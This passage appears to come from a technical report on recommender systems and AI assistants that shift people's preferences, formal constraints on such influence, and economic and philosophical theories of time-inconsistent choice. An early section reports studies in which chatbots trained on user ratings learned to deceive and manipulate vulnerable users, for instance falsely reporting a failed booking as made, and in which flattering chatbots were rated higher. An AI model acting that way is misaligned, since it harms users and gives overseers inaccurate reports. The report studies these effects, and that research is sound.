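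Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up immediate reward, a different learner received the later gain. The rotation worked well in the simple tests but not in the news service.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict how a recommender would influence users before it was deployed. They trained a neural network on simulated users' past choices to infer their preferences and predict how a new recommender would change them. Its predictions were almost as good as those of a method that was given the true rules for how preferences change. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences towards the same point, and a short-sighted recommender did so less strongly. Under random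 recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

The study uses random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. For each chosen item, it compares how much the user values it after the system's recommendations with how much they would have valued it after random ones. If the user values a video at 9 but would have valued it at 4 after random recommendations, the difference of 5 counts against the recommender. On this kind of measure, the reinforcement learning system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system trained with a penalty for such differences.

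The simulated users' preferences do change in this study, but by rules taken from an earlier economic model. The penalised system's lead is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers trained it to avoid what the measure counts as bad. The measure can also be negative. If a system leads someone into a life they come to dislike, as with Derek, the changed person values that life less than the unchanged person would have, and the difference counts in the system's favour.

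Research on language models offers clearer examples of exploited feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Extra safety training and automatic filtering of bad answers helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

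In one setting, a chatbot learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking had failed. A user who believes this gives a high rating but would lower it if they knew the truth. The chatbot has exploited the user's feedback without changing what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues' formalism would still classify the lie as a change of reward function, because its θ includes beliefs. The distinction matters to a designer because checking whether the booking exists would expose the lie, but no such check would reveal a change in taste.

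### Evidence from real users

Experiments with real people show that systems can change them, but they seldom test whether a system learned to do so for reward. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering the news feed changed the emotions people expressed. The researchers chose the alterations, so the experiment does not show an algorithm learning that influencing people increases its reward. Expressed emotion is also only indirect evidence about someone's reward function.

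They also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which some people gave up Facebook. Those people read less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The study comes unusually close to comparing outcomes with and without a real system. It suggests that using Facebook affected political attitudes, but it measures the effect of the whole service, including friends' posts, rather than that of any one recommendation policy.

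A more recent study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tested the effects of chatbot flattery in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. After talking to a chatbot that took their side, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

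The answers changed participants' judgements and intentions, which goes beyond exploiting their feedback. It is less clear whether participants' underlying values changed, since someone who wrongly believes they are blameless may still care about fairness. The answers that changed people also received better ratings, which is worrying because training on those ratings would favour such answers. The experiments did not include that training, and they do not show how long the effects last.

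### Second-order preferences

One response is to ask people which changes they want. In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George discusses second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't. George argues that markets serve such wishes badly, since a company can profit by creating desires its customers would rather not have.

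In a DR-MDP, a designer could represent second-order preferences by letting a reward function score the change from θ to θ′ as well as the ordinary step. This could separate Bob from Diana, whose rewards are otherwise identical. Over three steps, real-time scoring gives 100 for influencing either of them and 30 for doing nothing. Suppose natural Bob scores becoming a conspiracy theorist at −80, while tired Diana would like to become someone who enjoys exercise and scores that change at 20. Influence is then worth 20 for Bob and 120 for Diana, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the system should influence only Diana.

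This improves on the original model by including second-order preferences, which matter in both stories. But second-order preferences can also change. Influenced Bob may be glad he changed and dread changing back. A system could also first persuade natural Bob that open-minded people enjoy conspiracy theories, and he might then welcome the change. The designer still has to decide whose second-order preferences count and when to ask about them.

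### Limits on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran's January 2026 paper proposes explicit limits on how a system may change someone. In their model, the state of the world and the person's preferences θₜ and beliefs can change at each step t. The probabilities of their next values depend on their current values, the system's action, and how designers present information and options. The system estimates R⋆, the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory, and tries to maximize its expected value under that estimate, using only policies that satisfy certain constraints.

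Two of the constraints cap inner conflict and later dissatisfaction. A third, bounded influence, directly limits how far a policy π may move someone's preferences from where they would be under a baseline policy π₀. The gap at step t is

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] ),

where d is some measure of distance. The sum of the gaps must not exceed a budget B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max. If natural Bob counts as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps creates a gap of 1 after each step, for a total of 3. A budget of 2 would rule this out.

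The formula has two weaknesses. First, it compares only averages. Suppose someone would stay at 0 on a political scale from −1 to 1 without the system, but the system makes them equally likely to end up at either extreme. Their expected position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this change because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences.

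Second, Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. With δ_max at 0.3, a system could move someone by 0.3 in a single step, but could not move them by 0.4 over 40 steps of 0.01 each. To limit speed, the constraint would have to cap how much that distance changes from one step to the next.

Under the fourth constraint, epistemic integrity, the expected error in each factual belief that shapes preferences must not increase from one step to the next. This would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories gave him false beliefs, and would still allow the trainer to nudge Diana. It gives a reason for treating the two cases differently that doesn't depend on which self gives the higher scores. The constraint could be too strict for teaching, where a simplified explanation may introduce a small error that a later lesson corrects.

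Under the fifth constraint, which has no formula, the system should favour policies that keep a person's future options open when it is unsure what that person wants. Kanwal and Tran do not specify how unsure the system must be, or how much well-being it should give up to preserve an option.

They also leave several modelling decisions to future research: how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction, distance and factual error, and where to set the limits. Some of these choices could determine the result entirely. For example, with a budget of 3 and a δ_max of 1, bounded influence would allow the system to convert Bob for all three steps.

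The framework also does not rank its constraints or specify a fallback for when no policy satisfies all of them. This could happen when someone already has severe inner conflicts or is picking up false beliefs from friends, because even doing nothing could then violate the constraints.

The target, R⋆, raises the same problem that the constraints were meant to help with. It includes both objective aspects of a good life and the satisfaction of the person's own preferences, with no rule for weighing the two. Because those preferences change over time, someone must also decide which version R⋆ should count.

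## Successive selves as players in a game

A designer can build a system that keeps to one version of a person's preferences. People acting for themselves have less control, because their preferences may have changed by the time they make later decisions. This can lead to time inconsistency, where a plan that is best now will not be best when the time comes to carry it out. To study this problem, economists often treat the decision-maker at each time as a separate player with a separate reward function, and work out how these players will act.

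### Six tomorrow or ten the day after

Suppose someone gives full weight to today's reward and half weight to every later one, whether it comes tomorrow or in a year. Economists call this present bias. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give the usual formula:

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β Σ δᵏ u(cₜ₊ₖ), with k running from 1 to the end of the horizon.

Here cₜ is consumption at time t, u turns it into a reward, δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β scales down all future rewards. In this example β is 0.5 and δ is 1. The person can take a reward of 6 tomorrow or wait for 10 the day after.

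| Standpoint | Take 6 tomorrow | Wait for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | ½·6 = 3 | ½·10 = 5 |
| Tomorrow | 6 | ½·10 = 5 |

A naive planner doesn't foresee the reversal, so she expects to wait but then takes the 6. A sophisticated planner foresees it but has no way to prevent it, so she takes the 6 too. A committed planner binds herself today and gets the 10. By today's scores, this raises the value of her plan from 3 to 5, so she would give up as much as 2 today to be able to bind herself. A penalty of more than 1 for taking the 6 would be enough to make her wait.

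Foresight makes a difference once she can act today on the reversal she predicts. Suppose she can also take 4 now and forgo the later rewards. The naive planner turns down the 4 because she expects waiting to be worth 5, and she ends up with the 6. The sophisticated planner knows that if she waits she will take the 6 tomorrow, which is worth only 3 today, so she takes the 4. Although she predicts her own behaviour correctly, she gets the smallest of the three rewards. All three of her selves would have preferred the 10 to the 4. The 10 is worth 5 to today's self, 5 to tomorrow's and 10 to the last, while the 4 is worth at most 4 to each of them, assuming they don't give a past reward more than full weight.

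### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people will stick to their plans even though nothing unexpected happens. He considered someone who has to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. At time τ, this person multiplies the utility of consumption at date t by a weight λ(t − τ), which depends only on the delay. The best plan makes the last unit consumed at each date equally valuable after weighting. How much goes to date t₁ and how much to a later date t₂ therefore depends on the ratio

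λ(t₂ − τ) / λ(t₁ − τ).

The plan remains the best one as τ advances only if this ratio stays the same. This holds for every pair of dates only if λ shrinks by the same proportion over every equal stretch of time, which means λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, known as exponential discounting. Under present bias, the ratio of the weight on the day after tomorrow to the weight on tomorrow is 1 when evaluated today but ½ when evaluated tomorrow.

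Strotz's proof covers only weights that depend on delay. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the more general condition for consistency, which is that the weight placed at time t on date s must have the form σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ of the calendar date. Someone who especially looks forward to champagne on her birthday can therefore be consistent, as long as the extra weight she gives that date doesn't grow as it approaches. Chen and Allen's date-dependent discount factors keep plans consistent for the same reason.

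Research in experimental psychology suggests that people and other animals often reverse their preferences as a smaller reward comes close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more trivial indulgence each time a contribution is due.

*The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) argues that such reversals follow from being properly forward-looking. On this view, a forward-looking person cares about her overall well-being in every future period, which includes how she will then feel about her own future. For example, suppose that over three days she counts today's pleasure in full, tomorrow's overall well-being at ½ and the third day's at ¼. Tomorrow's well-being includes half of the third day's pleasure, so that pleasure counts twice, for a total weight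 of ½·½ + ¼ = ½. Her weights on the three days' pleasures are therefore 1, ½ and ½, the same present bias as in the earlier example.

Plans can become inconsistent even when tastes and discounting stay fixed. Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, describe a traveller who wants the shortest expected journey with a variance of at most 360 squared minutes. The best plan is to drive to a junction where he will learn about the traffic, then take a detour if it is normal and a risky direct road if it is busy. But if he reaches the junction and traffic is busy, the variance of the direct road from there exceeds his limit, so he replans and takes the detour. He therefore takes the detour in all conditions and arrives five minutes later than he would have by a route that avoided the junction.

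### Pollak's correction

Strotz saw two sensible responses to inconsistency. One is precommitment, as when he chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. He thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

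His method for finding that plan was wrong. He concluded that a consistent planner should discount exponentially, at the rate her true weights are falling at the present moment. Robert Pollak corrected him in 1968, using a form of backward induction. Encarnacion's *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem* sets out the procedure. For any stock it might inherit, each self chooses its favourite among the plans that the later selves would carry out. Pollak then lets the number of decision points grow without limit.

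Suppose someone has 12 units of food for three days, a present bias of 0.5 and logarithmic utility, so each doubling of a day's food adds the same amount of utility. On day two she will weight that day's meal twice as heavily as the next day's, so she will split the remaining food two to one. She knows this on day one, and her best choice then is to eat half the food.

| Planner | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
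|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Sophisticated, by Pollak's method | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Strotz's rule (weights 1, ½, ¼) | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Committed | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The first self would not follow the plan from Strotz's rule, because it does better by eating 6. Strotz's derivation let each self rearrange consumption within a very short interval but held fixed the amount left for later, even though a real self also chooses that amount.

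Encarnacion objects that Pollak's method restricts what later selves may do, which amounts to the precommitment that was assumed to be impossible. This objection seems mistaken, because the second self eats 4 of the remaining 6 units by choice. Encarnacion proposes instead replacing the true weights with exponential ones that preserve the overall balance between present and future. But this works only if her later selves also adopt the new weights, and if she could rely on them to do that, the original problem would not arise.

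The naive and sophisticated plans agree here because the utility is logarithmic, but in general they differ. When they agree, an observer may see no sign of changing tastes. For example, someone with permanent weights of 3, 2 and 1 on the three days would also eat 6, 4 and 2. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which the two plans coincide and a single unchanging utility function explains them. *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* (Donaldson and Selden, 1981) shows that purchases can confirm or refute a change of taste only if one first restricts the preferences people might have.

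Gul and Pesendorfer look for evidence in choices between sets of options. The present-biased eater would like a box that locks away 3 units until day three, but the person with permanent weights would never want one. If people strictly prefer a set with an option removed, they must expect that they would otherwise have chosen that option.

### The potential addict

Under present bias, preferences reverse as time passes, whatever the person does. Peter Hammond's 1976 paper *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* gives an example in which the person's own action causes the reversal. She decides whether to try an addictive drug and, if she tries it, then decides whether to stop or carry on. Before she tries it, her first choice is to try it and stop, her second is never to try it, and her last is to become addicted. Once she has tried it, she prefers carrying on to stopping.

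| Planner | First choice | Second choice | Rank by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | try it | carry on | worst |
| Sophisticated | don't try it | – | middle |
| Committed | try it, with stopping guaranteed | stop | best |

The sophisticated planner avoids addiction by not taking the actions that would lead its later self to choose it. This strategy wasn't available to the present-biased planner, because its preferences would change as time passed, whatever it did.

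Hammond asked whether the resulting choices are coherent, meaning that they could come from one ranking of the outcomes. The sophisticated planner's choices are not. She never tries the drug when all three outcomes are possible, but if addiction becomes impossible, she tries it and stops. Removing an outcome she would have avoided anyway has changed her choice between the other two. The naive planner's choices are also incoherent, because she ends up addicted although she would choose abstinence if addiction were the only alternative. Hammond proved, under some special assumptions, that naive and sophisticated choices are coherent only when they coincide.

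### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen proposed another type of planner, the resolute planner, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). She plans to try the drug and then stop, and she stops because that was her plan. She gets the same result as the committed planner without a lock, a contract or a penalty.

Critics object that when the moment comes, she prefers to carry on, and instrumental rationality seems to require people to act on their current preferences. If she stops anyway, she acts against her preference for the sake of one she no longer holds. If the resolution has changed her preference, she has no conflict left to resolve, and the example no longer involves a reversal of tastes.

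McClennen's defence is that a person who always gives way to her latest preference does worse, by standards she herself can recognise, than one who can carry out a plan. The argument is most convincing when every self gains. If the person choosing between 4, 6 and 10 is resolute, each of her selves does better than under sophisticated planning. The argument is much less convincing for the addict, because stopping benefits only the earlier self, not the self who has to stop.

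The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains resolve without requiring anyone to act against her present preference. In his view, people often treat a choice as a test of how they will act in similar cases later, which puts them in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their own future states. Suppose the choice between 6 now and 10 the next day will come up twice, and she believes she will do the same both times. Taking the 6 is then worth 6 + 3 = 9 to her, and waiting is worth 5 + 5 = 10, so one further occasion is enough to make waiting the better choice. Ainslie calls the resulting intentions personal rules. They depend on her belief that one lapse makes the next more likely, and she may abandon that belief by deciding that this occasion is an exception. They also offer little help with a decision that arises only once.

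### Equilibrium policies in an MDP

Each self's choice depends on what it expects later selves to do, so the natural solution is an equilibrium. In the notation of the DR-MDP, the person in condition θ at time t chooses an action a to maximise

E [ Σ R_θ(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁) ], with k running from t to H − 1,

where aₜ = a and all later actions follow the policy π. A policy is an equilibrium if, at every time and in every combination of s and θ, the action it prescribes is a best choice in this sense. The present self uses its own θ to score the later steps, but the later selves choose by theirs. The condition also covers situations that π never reaches, so that no self relies on a later self to do something it would refuse to do. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. (For present bias, the rewards also need each date's discount weights.)

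The Bellman equation no longer works as it stands, because the next self would calculate Vₜ₊₁, the value of what follows, with a different reward function. Backward induction therefore has to keep a separate set of values for each standpoint. Let W_η(t, s, θ) be the total that standpoint η assigns to everything from time t on, when the person is in condition θ. Then

W_η(t, s, θ) = Σ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a*) [ R_η(s, a*, s′) + W_η(t + 1, s′, θ′) ],

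summed over s′ and θ′. The action a* is the one that makes the right-hand side largest when η = θ, because the person in condition θ does the choosing. Once a* is known, the same equation gives the values for every other η.

Suppose Bob picks his own videos for three steps. Natural Bob knows that if he watches conspiracy theories he will become someone who keeps watching them, so he never starts. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, he keeps watching. Either way, he stays as he began, much as he does under lock-in. Unlike the real-time objective, the game leaves natural Bob unchanged, because the players who could convert him give no weight to the pleasure of the person he would become.

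In continuous time, a self that controls a single instant cannot affect anything. Ekeland and Lazrak (2006), in *Being serious about non-commitment*, solve this by letting each self bind its immediate successors for a short time ε and then shrinking ε to zero. Their equilibrium equation resembles the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time version of Bellman's, but has an extra term that depends on the whole future path. With exponential discounting, the two equations are the same.

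### When no consistent plan exists

Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari showed in 1973 that there may be no consistent plan to find. Gul and Pesendorfer give a version of their example with a present bias of 0.5, no other discounting, and rewards equal to consumption. There are four periods:

1. The first self picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8, and consumes 1 − γ.
2. The second self either consumes 0.4 and secures 1 for each of the last two periods, or consumes 1 and leaves the third self a choice.
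3. If given that choice, the third self takes γ at once or waits for 1 in the fourth period.

The third self values waiting at ½, so she takes γ if it is above ½ and waits if it is below. If the third self will wait, the second self gets 1 + ½ = 1.5 by consuming 1, which beats the 1.4 from securing the later periods. If the third self would take γ, consuming 1 is worth at most 1.4 to the second self, so she secures the later periods. The first self prefers this, since it gives her 2.2 − γ in total rather than 2 − γ.

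| γ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First self's total | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.699 | 1.69 | 1.6 |

The first self wants the smallest γ above 0.5, but no such number exists. At exactly 0.5 the third self is indifferent, and consistent planning breaks the tie in favour of the second self, who wants the third to wait. If the third self took the 0.5 instead, the first self could get 1.7 and there would be a solution.

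Peleg and Yaari's remedy lets each self's behaviour depend on the options that earlier selves faced, as well as on what they consumed. This ensures that a solution exists, but Gul and Pesendorfer point out that behaviour may then jump after a tiny change in the options. They also prove that, with more than three periods, consistent planning fails to give an answer to some problems if preferences are continuous, more consumption is always better, and selves can disagree even over small stakes.

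The difficulty doesn't arise for most MDPs in this report. If γ had to be a multiple of 0.01, the first self would choose 0.51. When there are finitely many states, reward parameters, actions and steps, backward induction always produces an equilibrium, as long as the modeller fixes how each self breaks ties. If there is no last step but rewards are discounted, a standard fixed-point argument shows that some equilibrium uses the same rule at every step, though the rule may have to choose actions at random. Anna Jaśkiewicz and Andrzej Nowak extended this in 2021 to a large class of present-biased MDPs with continuous states, provided that random noise smooths the transitions between states. Ekeland and Lazrak's guarantee for continuous time is weaker because it covers only a period close to the final date.

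### When there are too many

A problem without a last step can also have several equilibria. Suppose the choice between 6 now and 10 the next day comes up every week forever, with a present bias of 0.5 and a weekly discount factor of 0.9. If every later self will take the 6 whatever happens, the present self should take it too, because 10 the next day is worth only 5 to it now. Always taking the 6 is therefore an equilibrium.

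In another equilibrium, each self waits for the 10 if no earlier self has lapsed, and takes the 6 otherwise. A self that lapses gains 1 but turns the 10 into a 6 in every later week. At half weight, that is a loss of 2 a week, or 18 in all after weekly discounting, so no self lapses. Each self values this equilibrium at 50 and always taking the 6 at 33. Ainslie's personal rules may work this way. If the last week were known, the rule would fail in every week, because the last self would have nothing to lose by taking the 6, then neither would the self before it, and so on back to the first.

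The selves may not settle on the equilibrium they all prefer. After a lapse, the present self would do best to forgive it and start the rule again, and if every lapse is forgiven, there is no reason not to lapse. In *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, Asheim (1997) therefore argues that consistent planning needs a stricter condition than subgame perfection, and connects this condition with the question of whether a group would renegotiate its own agreements. Having several equilibria also makes the model less useful for prediction. In Ekeland and Lazrak's model of economic growth, exponential discounting determines the long-run level of capital, but other kinds of discounting leave a range of possible levels, which shrinks as the discounting gets closer to exponential.

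### Prediction and advice

In an equilibrium, each self does what is best given what the others will do. Someone who cannot bind herself has good reason to follow it, but the result may not be good, since every self may prefer another outcome, as with the person who takes 4 today or always takes the 6. Ekeland and Lazrak make the same comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. An assistant that could hold the 10 in safekeeping would have no reason to reproduce the equilibrium. When the selves disagree, the game gives power to whoever acts first or can act last, regardless of whose evaluation deserves more weight.

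Gul and Pesendorfer question whether there are conflicting selves. The person choosing between 6 and 10 may have one constant ranking, in which getting the 10 with the 6 out of reach is best, taking the 6 is next, and getting the 10 after struggling to resist the 6 is worst. Her behaviour would be the same, but a lock would benefit her at every moment, whereas with conflicting selves it would help today's self at the expense of tomorrow's. This reading makes it easier to judge whether a policy helps her, but her behaviour alone cannot show that the reading is correct.

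Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", so weighting the selves raises the familiar problems of comparing one person's welfare with another's. In practice, he suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as the dates concerned are not close. This works well for present bias, because today's self and every earlier one agree that 10 is better than 6, and only the self with the 6 in reach disagrees. It works less well for the tea drinker, whose January and March selves would disagree about sugar even for a cup ten years away.

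## Combining the evaluations of several selves or several people

When a person's selves disagree, as the tea drinker's do about sugar, one can combine all their evaluations instead of trusting a single self. Groups of people do something similar when they share a budget or a robot. Combining evaluations requires weights, which set how much each self or person counts, and usually a common scale for their scores. The combined reward function can change over time even if no individual's reward function does.

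### Pettigrew's weighted average

The philosopher Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves. To value a way her life could go, the person takes the utility that each of her selves in that life assigns to it, multiplies it by that self's weight, and adds up the results. The weights sum to one. If she is unsure how her life will go, she averages over the possibilities using her present beliefs, so an option a is worth

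V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(s).

Here s is a possible life, and P(s | a) is the probability she now gives s if she chooses a. Uₛ,ᵢ(s) is the utility that her self at time i in life s assigns to that life, and αₛ,ᵢ is that self's weight.

Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but uses only the present self's beliefs. All the selves aim at true beliefs, so none can complain if the present self relies on its own after considering what it knows about theirs. They share no such aim in what they value, so a self would have grounds to complain if the decision ignored its utilities.

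In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. Police work leaves little room for self-direction, which she would find frustrating now, but the job would probably make her value conformity more.

| Evaluator | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, as a police officer | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, as a conservation officer | 3 | 5 |

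Suppose she gives her past selves no weight, her present self a weight of α and her later self the rest. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation work is worth 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7 and choose conservation if it is above. For example, police work is worth 6.5 if her present and later selves have equal weight, but only 4.4 if her present self has a weight of 0.8.

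The police officer's score of 1 for conservation work is not counted, because only the selves who exist in a life evaluate it. The rule can therefore favour creating a self who is easy to satisfy, much as the real-time reward objective does. Over three steps, natural Bob scores a run of conspiracy theories at −300 and influenced Bob scores it at 300. Doing nothing scores 30, because natural Bob is the only self in that life and he scores it at 30. If natural Bob has a weight of α, the conspiracy theories score 300 − 600α, which is more than 30 when α is below 0.45, so the system should then show them. A higher weight on the present self protects him but brings the rule closer to the initial reward objective.

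### Why a weighted sum

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for agents that serve several objectives. It assumes that each individual, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries in line with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. It also assumes Pareto indifference, which means that if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. The group's values must then have the form

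V_group = c + Σ wᵢVᵢ,

where the constant c and the weights wᵢ are the same for every lottery.

By Pareto indifference, the group's value for a lottery depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. Each individual values an even mixture of two lotteries at the average of the two lotteries' values, and the group must do the same. Uneven mixtures work the same way with a weighted average, so the group's value must be a linear function of the individuals' expected utilities.

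The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They may even be negative, unless the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and nobody opposes. Pitis uses the weaker condition, which omits this requirement, to allow for a sociopath whose wishes the group should oppose. The theorem also doesn't provide a common scale for the members' evaluations, and the weights mean little without one.

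Pettigrew's own argument is that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. For example, Aneri's present scores are 3 and 5, and the police officer's are 10 and 1. A compromise of 3 and 1 is 4 away from the present scores and 7 away from the police officer's. A compromise of 4.75 and 4, which gives the present self three quarters of the weight, is closer to both, at distances of about 2 and 6. Pettigrew shows that for every compromise that is not a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to everyone's views, and that no alternative to a weighted average is closer to everyone. The result uses ordinary straight-line distance, which he derives from five conditions. One of them is that two people's views get no further apart when they form the same view about something new.

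This is a good argument for averaging within a single group of selves. Aneri, however, has to compare the average for a life that contains a police officer with the average for a life that doesn't. The distance argument doesn't justify that comparison, which is where adding a new, contented self can change the result.

### Objections and replies

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know what some experiences are like until they have them. Someone who has never had a child would then be unable to assign a utility to parenthood for her later self. Pettigrew replies that she can treat the utility as one more uncertain quantity. If 40% of parents like her value parenthood at 2 and 60% value it at 4, she can use the average, 3.2. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's reports, rather than on imagining her own future, would not be authentic. The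 average is also usable only if other parents' scores are on the same scale as hers, and comparing different people is often harder than comparing one person's selves.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's paper *Big Decisions* (2006) suggests another approach, asking which preferences one would prefer to have. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity, so on this view he should spend time with a more light-hearted friend. Pettigrew objects that such second-order preferences can change too, as Bob's might.

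Some choices will seem mistaken afterwards whichever option a person takes. Krister Bykvist gives the example of someone considering marriage, and Pettigrew's version is about a novelist, Cheragh. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will think it wasn't worth writing. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it. She therefore can't decide by asking which choice she will be glad of later, but she can decide by taking a weighted average of her present and later selves' evaluations. Suppose the novel is worth 8 to her now and would be worth 3 to her after writing it, while a life without it is worth 4 to her now and later. She should write it if her present self's weight is above 0.2.

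As a guide to action, the theory is weakest on how to set the weights. Burri (2022) points out in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that, on Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights sum to one. In one example, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that once retired he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves who share more of one's present values and memories, which favours the charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. The same reasoning tells her to commit to the portraits, though many people would think her later values are better. Pettigrew's theory can treat that judgement as a further reason for choosing certain weights, but it gives no basis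 for making the judgement.

Weights based on closeness to the present self also change as time passes. Suppose each of Fernando's selves scores its preferred use of the money at 10 and the other use at 0, and he always gives 80% of the weight to the self who is deciding.

| When he decides | Give to charity | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 2 |
| Once retired | 2 | 8 |

This is another source of time inconsistency. Fernando would pay to bind himself now and pay again later to undo it. He could avoid this by keeping each self's weight constant throughout his life, but then he couldn't always favour the self closest to him. Pettigrew denies that being exploitable in this way makes someone irrational. That seems right in Fernando's case, because he has changed his mind and isn't confused at either time. It is less helpful to the designer of a long-lived assistant, who has to decide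 when to set the weights and whether to let them change.

Pettigrew also considers Matthias Hild's objection that the recommendation can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In the 2018 draft's example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. All his possible selves value being her parent at 2 and not being her parent at 1, so he should adopt. When he divides the outcomes by whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, his calculation gives adoption a value of 0, so he should not adopt. But that calculation assigns a probability of one third to futures in which he becomes wrongly certain about her personality, which the beliefs in the example rule out. With the correct probabilities, adoption is worth 2 under both descriptions. The problem can still arise in other cases, for instance if the weights depend on how his values develop. Pettigrew's remedy is to describe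 outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of his selves cares about.

### Putting selves on one scale

In Aneri's table, the police officer's 10 counts as twice the present Aneri's 5, which assumes intertemporal comparability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method can measure each self's utilities separately. If someone is indifferent between getting a job for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, the job lies 70% of the way up her scale. But the method doesn't determine which numbers belong at the top and bottom of the scale.

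One way to put different selves' utilities on a common scale is to give every self's worst outcome a 0 and its best outcome a 1. In each step of Bob's case, this rule gives each Bob a 1 for the action he favours and a 0 for the other. Showing Bob conspiracy theories for the first time then loses a point that later steps never recover, so influencing him never raises the total when each step is scored by his reward function at that time. The rule would also erase the benefit of the daily pill, because rescaling removes the 20 points that a good mood adds to every score. Pettigrew rejects the rule because it makes utilities depend on imagination. Someone could raise the utility of his lemon ice cream by imagining more horrifying outcomes.

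Harsanyi proposed asking one person to compare lives by imagining being each person. Aneri could judge, for instance, whether she would rather be her friend Ben with one outcome or her friend Camille with another. In principle she could compare her own selves in the same way, but she would have to imagine a later self accurately, so Paul's objection applies fully.

Another approach is to look for things whose value hasn't changed. Aneri will presumably like chocolate ice cream as much after joining the police as before. But she can't eat ice cream without having some job, and the value of that whole situation does change. At most, she can say that she prefers chocolate to vanilla by as much as before. That fixes the size of a unit but not the zero point, and she needs both. Adding 5 to all the police officer's scores would leave the gap between the two jobs unchanged, yet Aneri should then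 join the police whenever α is below 5/6 instead of 5/7. The zero point matters because the police officer exists in only one of the two lives, so the added points don't cancel.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare the change in an outcome's value over time with the difference in value between two outcomes. Suppose Aneri now values her dream job at 12, conservation work at 5 and police work at 3. If she judges that joining the police would raise the value of police work to her by as much as the gap between the dream job and conservation work, its later value is 3 + 7 = 10. A suitable second judgement of this kind, about another outcome, fixes the rest of the scale. This requires less of her than measuring the absolute strength of a desire. But she still has to compare a gap she feels now with a change she hasn't been through, or wait until afterwards and rely on her memory of how she used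 to feel.

If each self could revise its scores after seeing the other's, the two Bobs could outbid each other without end. Over three steps, natural Bob can block the influence by lowering his score for the first showing from −100 to −171, and influenced Bob can restore it by raising his scores from 100 to 101. Neither has to be dishonest, since natural Bob may sincerely believe that no amount of later enjoyment could justify the change. A cap on the scores would end the contest, but it would also help decide who wins. If scores were limited to between −100 and 100, influenced Bob would win because he scores two steps and natural Bob only one.

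### Fixed rewards with a changing combination

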